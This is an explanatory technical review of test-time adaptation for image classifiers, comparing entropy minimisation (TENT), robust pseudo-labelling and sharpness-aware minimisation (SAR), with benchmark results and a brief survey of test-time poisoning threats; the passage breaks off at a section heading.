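# Sharpness-aware minimisation and robust pseudo-labels as defences for test-time adaptation

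## What test-time adaptation is and how a test stream can damage it

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods keep updating a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled data it receives. The model is usually an image classifier, trained on labelled photographs and then deployed. Ordinarily its weights stay fixed after deployment, which works as long as the new images resemble the training images. When they differ, because of fog, a worn sensor or a different hospital scanner, accuracy drops, often steeply. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and the network before any adaptation is called the source model.

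Retraining would need labels for the new images and often the original training set, and whoever runs the model may have neither. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes that only the trained model and the incoming images are available. Its method, TENT, became the standard baseline. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes TTA with methods that change a system's stored state, as opposed to methods that use more computation on each answer and typically leave the model unchanged. Because the change is stored, an input that alters the model can also alter the answers that other people get.

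### One adaptation step

Images arrive in batches, commonly 64 or 200 at a time. Inside the network each image becomes a stack of channels, grids of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. A batch-norm layer rescales every channel:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),  y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the offset β are the affine parameters, which the network learned in training.

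In standard practice, μ and σ² also come from training and stay frozen. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed them from each test batch instead. Corrupted images push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, and the recomputed statistics bring them back. However, the prediction for an image then depends on the other images in its batch, which it does not when the statistics are frozen. For example, the same activation of 6 becomes +1 in a batch with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, but −1 in a batch with mean 8 and the same standard deviation.

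Other normalisation layers avoid this dependence. Layer norm computes the mean and variance over all the channels of a single image, while group norm, introduced in *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018), computes them separately for each group of channels in the image. Wu and He wanted a layer that worked with small batches. When they trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with batch norm, its error on ImageNet was 23.6% with 32 images per processor and 34.7% with two. With group norm, the error was 24.1% in both cases.

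Once the batch has passed through the network, TENT has a probability for every class and every image, but no labels to compare them with. It computes the entropy of each prediction:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. TENT averages entropy over the batch and moves γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, a small step in the direction that lowers the average. Wang and colleagues also tried updating all the weights, but this never improved on the unadapted model.

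Suppose the model gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, which have an entropy of 0.90 in natural logarithms. For simplicity, we take one gradient step of size 1 directly on the class scores to reduce the entropy. The probabilities become 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, and the entropy falls to 0.81. The model now assigns a higher probability to the correct class. If the photograph showed a dog and the model gave the same three probabilities, the step would be identical, because entropy depends only on the prediction. The probability of the true class would fall from 0.30 to 0.24, and the ordinary supervised loss, which requires the label, would rise from 1.20 to 1.41.

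Entropy minimisation helps only if the model is right more often than wrong on the images that most affect the update. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy do have lower error on corrupted images, which supports the method. Falls in entropy were less closely linked to falls in the true loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22 on one benchmark. A model can also trivially minimise entropy on a single image by putting all probability on the class it already ranks highest. TENT relies on the batch to prevent this, since all its images share the same γ and β. This protection sometimes fails, and the model then gives every input the same label, which is called collapse.

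Whether the model predicts or updates first matters for security. By default, TENT predicts first and then updates the affine parameters, so the recomputed statistics affect the current batch, but the parameter update takes effect only from the next one. Some later work assumes a service that updates before it predicts, in which case a bad image can harm the other images in its batch through both the statistics and the updated parameters.

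The other common training signal comes from pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as if they were true labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes the variants in terms of a teacher network that predicts and a student network that learns from the predictions. A hard pseudo-label keeps only the most likely class, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0, while a soft one keeps the probabilities. Entropy minimisation is then the special case in which the teacher and student are always the same network. All of these variants share the weakness in the example above. If the teacher calls the dog a cat, the student learns that it is a cat. Many methods discard pseudo-labels below some confidence threshold, which removes low-confidence mistakes but keeps high-confidence ones.

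### Benchmarks and measures

Most of the experiments use three collections of deliberately corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They applied 15 corruptions in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital), including low-light noise, motion blur, frost on the lens and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 test sets. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same kinds of corruption to small images in 10 and 100 classes.

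Accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly, and error is the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined the mean corruption error (mCE), which is the average of 15 ratios, one for each corruption. Each ratio is the model's error summed over the severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. An mCE therefore measures error relative to AlexNet's and can't be read as an error rate. Their ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9% of clean images and had an mCE of 76.7. Severity also matters when comparing papers, since some report results at the hardest level, some at the middle one and some averaged over all five.

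In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the source model had 40.8% error at the hardest level of CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing the batch-norm statistics reduced this to 17.3%, and TENT reduced it to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, error fell from 67.2% to 42.6% with recomputed statistics and to 37.3% with TENT. Most of the gain therefore comes from recomputing the statistics, which makes each prediction depend on the rest of the batch. On ImageNet-C, averaged over severities, error was 49.9% with recomputed statistics alone and 44.0% with TENT.

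These gains are largely on synthetic corruptions. TENT did not help on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, two test sets made by repeating the original datasets' collection procedures. It raised error from 71.3% to 79.8% on the shift between handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. Nado and colleagues also saw weaker results under more natural shifts. More recently, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of a model that matches images with text, also found that methods that adapt the normalisation layers do well on corruptions but are less competitive on natural and fine-grained shifts.

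Papers on attacks also report the attack success rate. Strictly, this is the share of targeted inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted. Some papers use the term for the error rate on other users' images, which is a different quantity because an untargeted attack can ruin accuracy without producing a chosen label.

### Three dangers in the stream

The word "robust" covers at least three things in this literature, and a method can have one without the others.

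Natural noise and class imbalance can damage adaptation without an attacker. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied streams that mix several corruptions, arrive in very small batches or present the classes in uneven order. All three conditions make batch-norm statistics unreliable, because a mixture has no single correct mean, a handful of images gives a poor estimate of any mean, and a run of one class pulls the estimate toward that class. Without adaptation, their ResNet-50 with batch norm classified 18.0% of images correctly at the hardest level of ImageNet-C. With TENT, its accuracy fell to 2.3% when the corruptions were mixed, 2.1% when the images arrived class by class, and 0.1% when the images arrived one at a time, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Group norm does not depend on batch statistics, but TENT still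 reduced a group-norm network's accuracy from 30.6% to 13.4% on the mixed stream.

In an evasion attack, somebody alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish robustness to such attacks from robustness to corruption. They define corruption robustness as average performance over disturbances that occur in the world, and adversarial robustness as the worst performance over all small disturbances tailored to the classifier. Good average performance is weak evidence of good worst-case performance. Evasion does not require a model that adapts, and in 2020 Wang and colleagues even suggested that adaptation might help to counter it.

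Test-time poisoning requires an attacker, who submits malicious samples. The model adapts to them and then misclassifies inputs that the attacker never touched. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, traced the harm to the shared batch-norm statistics and the weight update. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) presented an untargeted version that degraded four adaptation methods, including TENT and robust pseudo-labelling. The typical setting is a shared service. As Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) describe it in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, the attacker can submit images like any other customer but cannot see or change what other customers submit.

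Damage through the test stream does not fit neatly into standard security categories. The taxonomy of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), assigns poisoning to the training stage, when an adversary controls some of the training data, and evasion to the deployment stage, after training has ended. But a model that adapts at test time keeps training after deployment, using the test stream as its training data. The stream also lacks labels, so the operator cannot detect damage by measuring accuracy directly.

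A method that adapts to each image separately and then resets the weights avoids the poisoning problem, because nothing carries over from one user's image to another's. But it also loses most of the benefit of TTA. MEMO, which adapts to several altered copies of one image and then resets, learns nothing from the images it has already processed. In tests by Niu and colleagues, it took 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 images, while TENT took 110.

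### What the attacker may change and know

Attack experiments usually limit how far a malicious image may depart from an ordinary one. The common limit is a perturbation budget per pixel, which Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, write as a bound on the largest single change:

x̃ = x + δ, with |δ| ≤ b for every pixel value

Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8, so 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the values at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Wu and colleagues judged changes within this budget almost imperceptible.

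In evasion, the budget limits changes to the image that the model gets wrong, whereas in poisoning it limits changes to the attacker's own submissions and the victim's image stays the same. Wu and colleagues therefore set no budget in their main experiments and required only valid pixel values. The share of the batch that the attacker controls is a second limit that matters at least as much, so a success rate is hard to interpret without both figures.

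The other assumption to check is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's current weights. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could also read the benign images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Su and colleagues objected that this overstates the risk, since the weights change constantly on the provider's servers and customers do not see each other's queries. Their grey-box attacker knows only the architecture and the source model's weights, which is plausible whenever a company starts from a public model. They also ruled out attacks that inject all their samples before adaptation begins. Nguyen and Nguyen's grey-box attacker does not know which adaptation method is running either. The usual methods for attacking a model from outside work badly here because they query a fixed model repeatedly, and an adapting model changes with each query.

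Both remedies were originally designed for natural noise. Rusak and colleagues proposed robust pseudo-labelling because a teacher inevitably makes mistakes under distribution shift, and they wanted a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. Niu and colleagues brought sharpness-aware minimisation into TTA because certain noisy test images produce very large gradients, and they wanted weights that the resulting updates would disturb less. Both designs assume that bad samples occur by accident, rather than being chosen to get past the remedy.

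## 2021–2022: pseudo-labels trained with a noise-tolerant loss

When a model trains on its own predictions, the share of wrong labels equals its error rate. In the TENT experiments on ImageNet-C, about half of the pseudo-labels would have been wrong before the first weight update, even with recomputed batch-norm statistics.

Human annotators also make mistakes, though fewer, and several groups had already designed loss functions that tolerate some of them. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed one in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018). Rusak and colleagues applied it to pseudo-labels and called the result robust pseudo-labelling (RPL). In *Rethinking Precision of Pseudo Label* (2023), Han, Zeng and colleagues also treated wrong pseudo-labels as noise, but they changed the labels instead of the loss. Their method trains the model on the classes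 an image probably does not belong to, because a label such as "not a lorry" is right more often than one such as "a cat".

### Who teaches whom

Write t(c) for the probability that the teacher gives class c, and s(c) for the student's. The losses for hard and soft labels are then:

Hard labels: −log s(i), where i is the teacher's most likely class

Soft labels: −Σ t(c) log s(c)

The first loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the pseudo-label in place of the true label. The student and teacher both start as copies of the source model. Gradient descent updates the student's affine parameters γ and β. The teacher stays fixed until a copy of the current student replaces it, either after every epoch (one full pass over the test images) or after every step. Entropy minimisation replaces the teacher's probability t(c) with the student's s(c) in the soft-label loss, so its gradient also passes through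 the probabilities that serve as the label.

That last detail explains why soft labels barely helped. The gradient they give on the student's score for class c is s(c) − t(c), which is zero when the two networks are identical, so the student has almost nothing to learn. On the four ImageNet-C corruptions that Rusak and colleagues reserved for tuning, their unadapted ResNet-50 had an mCE of 69.5. Recomputing the statistics lowered it to 60.2, and adding soft labels lowered it only to 60.1. Hard labels lowered it to 53.8, or to 51.9 when the student skipped every image on which the teacher's confidence was below 0.5.

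### Generalised cross-entropy

RPL keeps the hard label and replaces cross-entropy with generalised cross-entropy. If p is the student's probability for the pseudo-label, the loss is

ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q,  with 0 < q ≤ 1

As the parameter q approaches 0, the loss approaches −log p by L'Hôpital's rule, which is cross-entropy. At q = 1, the loss is 1 − p, which is the mean absolute error up to a factor of two.

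Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A label given probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, so a few such labels can dominate an update. Mean absolute error can't exceed 1 in this form, and its sum over all c possible labels is c − 1 for any prediction. Because of this sum, if a fixed share of labels are wrong and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other classes, the expected loss is the loss on clean labels multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. As long as the multiplier is positive, the same network minimises both the noisy and the clean loss.

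The drawback of mean absolute error is slow learning. When Zhang and Sabuncu used it to train a network on clean CIFAR-100 labels, test accuracy peaked at 38.29% within 2,000 epochs. With cross-entropy, it reached 39.92% after seven epochs. They therefore proposed values of q between those that give mean absolute error and cross-entropy.

Differentiating both losses shows what the compromise does:

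∇(−log p) = −p⁻¹ ∇p

∇ℓ = −p^(q−1) ∇p = p^q × ∇(−log p)

The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. Rusak and colleagues used q = 0.8, so a pseudo-label with p = 0.3 keeps 0.3^0.8, or about 38%, of its cross-entropy gradient, while one with p = 0.95 keeps about 96%.

These percentages compare the two losses at the same p and don't give the absolute size of the pull. Cross-entropy pulls on the score of the labelled class with strength 1 − p. The new loss reduces this from 0.70 to 0.27 at p = 0.3, and from 0.050 to 0.048 at p = 0.95. The confident label's pull is weak under either loss, but it rises from 7% of the doubtful label's pull under cross-entropy to 18% under the new loss. RPL discounts doubtful labels but does nothing about confident wrong ones. If the model gives a photograph of a dog a 0.95 probability of being a cat, the label "cat" keeps almost all the pull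 it has under cross-entropy.

The discount also detects errors less reliably here than in the setting it came from. When an annotator mislabels an image, the network has usually learned from many correct labels that the image belongs to another class, so p is low because the network's prediction differs from the annotator's label. In self-training, the label comes from the network itself. If the teacher is a copy of the current student, the pseudo-label is the student's most likely class, and a low p can only mean that the prediction is uncertain. An older teacher's labels can differ from the student's predictions, but this didn't help in practice. RPL's mCE on the tuning corruptions was 54.0 when the teacher never changed, 49.7 when it changed every epoch and 49.2 when it changed at every step.

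Zhang and Sabuncu proved a guarantee for intermediate values of q, again for evenly spread errors. With 10 classes, 30% wrong labels and q = 0.8, their bound implies that minimising the loss on the noisy labels gives a clean loss at most 0.037 above the best possible, where the maximum loss is 1.25. But the proof assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. Pseudo-labels under distribution shift break this assumption. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 often labelled clip art and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". These errors are systematic, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the evidence for RPL has to come from experiments.

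### Results under natural shift

Rusak and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of epochs separately for RPL and entropy minimisation, using the four reserved corruptions, and then tested on the standard 15. Tuning each method separately makes the comparison fairer than one against published default settings. The figures below are mCE on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Model | No adaptation | Entropy minimisation | RPL |
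|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50, trained with heavy image augmentation | 53.6 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.4 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained with heavy image augmentation | 44.5 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on 3.5 billion weakly labelled images | 51.7 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 |

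RPL beat carefully tuned entropy minimisation on six of the seven models, usually by about one point. The gap between the two methods was much smaller than either one's gain over the unadapted model. For the plain ResNet-50, recomputed statistics alone gave 62.2 and TENT gave 53.5, so careful tuning of entropy minimisation accounts for 1.9 of the 3 points between TENT and RPL. EATA, a 2022 method that skips high-entropy images and penalises forgetting, reached 51.2. The value of q hardly mattered, as the best mCE on the tuning corruptions stayed between 49.1 and 49.5 for values from 0.5 to 0.9.

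RPL's lead over entropy minimisation was larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The ResNet-50's error fell from 63.8% to 56.1% with entropy minimisation and to 54.1% with RPL. On small datasets, entropy minimisation did better. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities, the error of a WideResNet, a common network for small images, fell from 26.5% to 13.7% with RPL and to 13.3% with entropy minimisation. The paper offers no firm explanation and recommends testing both methods on any new dataset.

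In the ResNet-50 comparison, RPL got its score after five passes over the test images and entropy minimisation after one, but a live stream normally allows only one pass. On the tuning corruptions, at the learning rate chosen for both methods, a single pass gave 51.1 for RPL and 50.0 for entropy minimisation (lower is better). RPL moved ahead only because it kept improving, to 48.9 after five passes, while entropy minimisation got worse. The number of passes doesn't explain every result in the table, since RPL also did better with EfficientNet-L2, where each method had only one pass.

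RPL tolerates further training better than entropy minimisation does, which is arguably its more interesting property. With a learning rate ten times higher, entropy minimisation took the ResNet-50 from 60.2 to 72.5 after one pass and 131.2 after five, which is worse than AlexNet. RPL reached 52.5 after one pass and 76.3 after five. The loss slows the deterioration but doesn't stop it, and Rusak and colleagues named instability over long adaptation as an important limitation of all these methods.

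Adaptation also made the models overconfident. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose under RPL from 2.3 to 10.6 on ImageNet-C, and from 2.9 to 18.7 at the hardest level. This is a problem for RPL because its loss barely discounts wrong labels when the model is confident in them.

Adaptation failed in two tests where most of the initial pseudo-labels were wrong. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassify them, so all of the ResNet-50's initial pseudo-labels were wrong. RPL raised its accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, where guessing would give 0.1%. On infographics, adaptation raised EfficientNet-L2's error from 77.9% to 94.3%, although the same procedure reduced its error on clip art from 45.0% to 37.9%. The paper's explanation is that the pseudo-labels for infographics were too poor to learn from.

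The choice of which parameters to update mattered more than the choice of loss. On the tuning corruptions, RPL reached 48.9 when it updated only the affine parameters, 51.5 when it updated every weight and 60.2 when it updated only the last layer. RPL also depended heavily on batch norm. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the error of a small WideResNet with batch norm from 25.8% to 15.1%, but only from 18.6% to 18.4% for a version with group norm, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

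### Conjugate pseudo-labels

RPL's loss came from the literature on noisy labels. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead searched for the best loss. Using labelled corrupted images, they trained a small neural network to turn a classifier's scores into a loss value, until adapting with that loss gave accurate classifiers. For a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, the search produced a function that looked almost exactly like entropy with a temperature, a number T that divides the class scores before they become probabilities. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 soften to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The learned loss gave 12.35% error and a fitted entropy function 12.32%, compared with 13.14% for TENT.

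For a classifier trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the search produced a quadratic function, which suggested that the best adaptation loss depends on the loss used in training. Goyal and colleagues explained this as follows. Many training losses have the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − yᵀh

where h is the vector of class scores and y is the label written as a vector. A well-trained network has scores close to the minimum of this loss on its training images. At the minimum the derivative with respect to h is zero, so y = ∇f(h). The scores alone therefore reveal which label would make them optimal, and ∇f(h) is the conjugate pseudo-label, named after the convex conjugate of f.

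For cross-entropy, f(h) is log Σ exp(h(c)), and its gradient is the vector of class probabilities. The conjugate pseudo-label is then the ordinary soft label, and the loss is the entropy, as in TENT. For squared error, the label is h itself and the loss is −½‖h‖². As in entropy minimisation, the gradient must also pass through the label, because if the label were fixed, the derivative would be ∇f(h) − y, which is zero at every step.

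The argument holds only if the source weights are reasonably close to optimal on the shifted images too. This is a version of the assumption behind all self-training, that the model is already mostly right.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues weakened the case for RPL. They gave every method a single pass and tuned the temperature on the reserved corruptions. The table shows percentage error for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, at the highest severity for the two CIFAR sets and averaged over severities for ImageNet-C.

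| Benchmark | Hard labels | RPL | RPL, tuned temperature | Entropy | Entropy, tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 13.95 | 13.97 | 12.85 | 13.07 | 12.51 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 45.22 | 39.80 | 36.37 | 41.15 | 36.10 |
| ImageNet-C | 45.43 | 45.68 | 45.61 | 45.82 | 45.36 |

Without a temperature, RPL beat entropy minimisation on CIFAR-100-C and narrowly on ImageNet-C. With one, entropy minimisation was ahead on all three benchmarks, and on ImageNet-C even plain hard labels with a confidence threshold beat RPL. Making the predictions less confident seems to provide much of the noise-tolerant loss's gain over TENT. Rusak and colleagues suggested that temperature stops the updates from taking the model too far. Tuning it requires labelled examples of some shift, which an operator may not have, but they also needed such examples to choose the learning rate and the number of epochs.

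Conjugate labels differ from soft labels when the training loss is not cross-entropy. One such loss is PolyLoss, which adds a multiple of 1 − p to cross-entropy, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. For a PolyLoss classifier trained on photographed house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, RPL reduced error from 28.33% to 19.73%, entropy minimisation to 14.28% and conjugate labels to 10.73%. On VisDA-C, where the shift is from synthetic to real images, conjugate labels reduced error from 58.13% to 38.42%. RPL reduced it to 45.44%, which was worse than the 40.43% achieved by the plain hard labels it was meant to improve on.

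Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, looked for a mathematical reason by modelling images from two classes as random points around μ and −μ, with Gaussian noise of variance σ². A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of wᵀx. Its error depends only on the angle between w and μ, and is lowest when they point the same way.

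Consider squared error with no noise, μ = (1, 0) and a starting vector w = (0.5, 1), which is 63 degrees off. A hard pseudo-label is +1 or −1, so the update stops once the classifier outputs exactly those values. That happens at w = (1, 1), which is still 45 degrees off. A conjugate label is the classifier's own output, and its loss rewards ever larger outputs. The first component keeps growing, the second stays at 1, and the angle shrinks towards zero. In general, the ratio of the useful component to the useless one grows at each step by the factor

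1 + η‖μ‖² / (1 + ησ²)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ = σ = 1, the ratio doubles about every eight steps.

The gap between the two kinds of label is real but narrow. The proof that hard labels fail covers the noiseless case, in which every image of a class is the same point and any classifier better than chance is already perfect. The failure is in the classifier's direction, which would reduce accuracy only if there were noise. More importantly, the failure depends on squared error. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, Wang and Wibisono proved that both kinds of label converge in the noiseless case, with the ratio growing like the logarithm of the number of steps. Conjugate labels were still better in their simulations. The theory doesn't cover generalised cross-entropy or more than two classes, and it assumes an unlimited supply of test images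 at each step, so it can't settle whether RPL's hard labels are a handicap.

### RPL in later comparisons

RPL's ImageNet-C scores were among the best of 2021, but they are now mainly of historical interest, and recent comparisons often omit the method. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) includes TENT, EATA and SAR, the sharpness-aware method of Niu and colleagues, among its baselines, but not RPL. *Family Matters* (2025) also omits RPL from its ImageNet-C results, where mean error was 56.2% without adaptation, 51.5% with TENT, 44.0% with SAR and 39.6% with REM, the best of the established methods there. These are plain error rates from a different protocol, so they can't be compared with RPL's mCE of 50.5.

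*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives a more direct comparison on CIFAR-10-C, where the model adapts to one corruption after another without a reset. Mean error was 43.5% for the source model, 20.7% for TENT, 20.3% for SAR, 17.8% for EATA and 17.1% for RPL. Several newer methods did better, including CoTTA at 16.2%, SoTTA, which combines sample selection with sharpness-aware updates, at 15.8%, and RMT, which trains the model to give consistent predictions, at 13.9%.

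RPL beats TENT here, reversing the 2021 result on the same dataset, and the error rates on individual corruptions suggest why. On Gaussian noise, usually the first corruption in the sequence, TENT had 24.8% error and RPL 25.2%. On JPEG compression, usually the last, TENT had 24.9% and RPL 18.8%. This fits the earlier finding that generalised cross-entropy helps most when adaptation runs for a long time. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes the build-up of errors as a weakness of both pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation. RPL appears to slow that build-up, even though it had no advantage at the start.

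## Early 2023: minimising entropy and sharpness together

RPL changes how strongly each pseudo-label influences the model. SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation), which Niu and colleagues published in early 2023, keeps the entropy loss but moves the model towards weights that a bad update can't easily disturb. "Reliable" refers to a filter on the test images, and "sharpness-aware" to an optimiser taken from ordinary supervised training.

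### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, but some do much worse than others on new data. One long-standing explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the weights. At a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, while at a flat minimum it hardly matters. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this idea into a training objective:

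minimise over w: max L(w + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here w is the vector of weights, L is the training loss and ε is any shift of the weights no longer than the radius ρ. The sharpness at w is the maximum of L(w + ε) over these shifts, minus L(w). Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises this maximum, and so minimises the loss and the sharpness together. The full objective also includes a standard penalty on large weights.

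Foret and colleagues justified the objective with a bound. With high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within the ball, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². The bound assumes that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution, and it applies only to the loss that SAM minimises. If that loss is entropy, which is computed without labels, the bound can at best guarantee that predictions are confident, not that they are correct.

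Searching the whole ball for its highest point would be far too slow, so SAM makes two approximations. The first treats the loss as a straight slope near w:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + εᵀ∇L(w)

On a straight slope, the highest point of the ball lies directly uphill, at

ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The second approximation concerns the gradient of L(w + ε̂). Strictly, ε̂ also changes when w changes, which adds terms with second derivatives. SAM drops them and applies the gradient from the uphill point to the original weights:

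w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε̂)

Each update needs two backward passes, one to find the uphill point and one to compute the gradient there. In one experiment, Foret and colleagues restored the second-order terms and test error rose, but they could not explain the increase.

The effect of the extra step can be seen in a loss with two weights, E = ½(a² + 100b²), which is flat along a and steep along b. At (1, 0.1), each weight contributes half of the loss of 1, and the gradient is (a, 100b) = (1, 10), with length 10.05. With ρ = 0.05, the uphill step is (0.005, 0.050) and leads to (1.005, 0.150), where the loss is 1.63 and the gradient is (1.005, 14.98). The gradient along b has risen from 10 to about 15, while the gradient along a has hardly changed. SAM therefore increases the update most in the directions where the loss is most sensitive. This loss has only one minimum, so SAM can change only the route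 to it. In a real network, the larger update can also move the weights out of a narrow minimum and into a wider one.

SAM finds flatter minima than ordinary training. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction, a measure of curvature, was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. SAM also reduced a ResNet-152's error on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%.

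SAM also tolerated wrong labels, although Foret and colleagues did not design it for this. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels flipped at random, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on clean test images and SAM reached 93.4%. With 80% flipped, the figures were 26.2% and 77.9%. Foret and colleagues listed 87.6% and 67.9% at the same two noise levels for generalised cross-entropy, the loss that RPL uses, but they took these scores from earlier literature instead of running the method on their own network.

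This tolerance depended heavily on the radius. In a variant that retrains on its own predictions, validation error at 60% label noise was 47.1% with ρ = 0.05, 8.7% with ρ = 0.1 and 23.3% with ρ = 0.2. The paper's table labels these figures as accuracy, but they only make sense as errors. At 80% noise, ρ = 0.05 worked best. Foret and colleagues could choose the radius using correctly labelled validation images, which the operator of an adapting model usually doesn't have. The flipped labels were also random, unlike the systematic mistakes a model makes under distribution shift.

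### What happens before a collapse

Niu and colleagues arrived at SAM by examining how TENT fails. They used a ResNet-50 with group norm, so unreliable batch statistics could not be the cause, and ran TENT on images with Gaussian noise in random order. At severity 3, adaptation worked and the gradient norm stayed within a stable range. At severity 5, the gradient norm suddenly jumped and then fell to almost zero, and the model collapsed.

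The fall to zero follows from the formula for entropy. The derivative of the entropy H with respect to the score of class c is

∂H/∂z(c) = −p(c) (log p(c) + H)

The gradient of the entropy with respect to every class score is zero once one class has all the probability. With two classes, the size of the gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is 0.20 when the favoured class has probability 0.9, and 0.007 when it has 0.999. A collapsed model is therefore stuck, because the loss that caused the collapse no longer provides a gradient to move it away.

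Niu and colleagues took the earlier jump in the gradient as a sign that certain noisy images produce large gradients and push the model towards collapse. The timing fits this explanation, but a model that is already failing could also produce large gradients.

Niu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, limiting the size of the gradient, on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches and uses layer norm. The model still collapsed when they capped the gradient's length at 1.0. With a cap of 0.1, it remained stable but barely improved on the unadapted model. Typical gradient lengths also differ between networks and between corruptions, so a cap that works for one stream may not work for another.

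### How SAR works

SAR selects the images it learns from by entropy, because the range of entropy depends only on the number of classes. In each batch, it skips every image whose prediction has an entropy above 0.4 × ln 1000, or about 2.76. This threshold is lenient enough to pass a prediction split evenly between as many as 15 classes, which has an entropy of 2.71.

High-entropy images often produce large gradients, so the filter removes many of the images that could cause harmful updates. However, even a fairly confident prediction can produce a large gradient, because the gradient on the weights depends both on the gradient on the class scores and on how strongly those scores react to the weights. The sharpness-aware step is meant to handle these remaining images. SAR computes the entropy gradient on the images that passed the filter, moves the affine parameters a distance of 0.05 in the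 direction that increases entropy, computes the gradient again there, and uses this second gradient to update the original parameters. Niu and colleagues reasoned that a noisy update does less damage on a flat part of the entropy surface.

This argument applies better to a single bad update than to a long series of them. At SAR's ResNet learning rate of 0.00025, and ignoring momentum, one update would need a gradient of length 200 to move the weights out of a ball of radius 0.05. Many ordinary updates in the same direction can move them just as far.

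Flatness doesn't rule out collapse either. A model that assigns every image to one class with complete confidence has zero entropy, and its entropy stays almost zero when its weights shift slightly. It is therefore at a flat minimum and satisfies SAR's objective about as well as any set of weights could, although the sharpness-aware step can make the model less likely to reach that minimum.

SAR therefore includes a reset. It keeps a running average of the entropy of the images that pass the filter, weighting the old average by 0.9 and the new value by 0.1. If the average drops below 0.2, SAR restores the affine parameters of the source model. A prediction of 95% for one class and 5% for another has an entropy of about 0.2, so the reset happens only when the model is almost certain about nearly every image. The saved parameters take up little memory, but a reset discards everything the model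 has learned from the stream.

As a further safeguard, which the paper discusses less, SAR freezes the last of the ResNet's four groups of layers and the last three blocks of the ViT. Earlier work had found that changes to these layers do the most harm.

SAR needs two backward passes per update, but its filter saves most of the extra time by leaving out images. On the Gaussian noise images, the ResNet learned from only 12,710 of 50,000, or about 16 in a batch of 64. SAR took 115 seconds and TENT took 110.

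### What each part contributes

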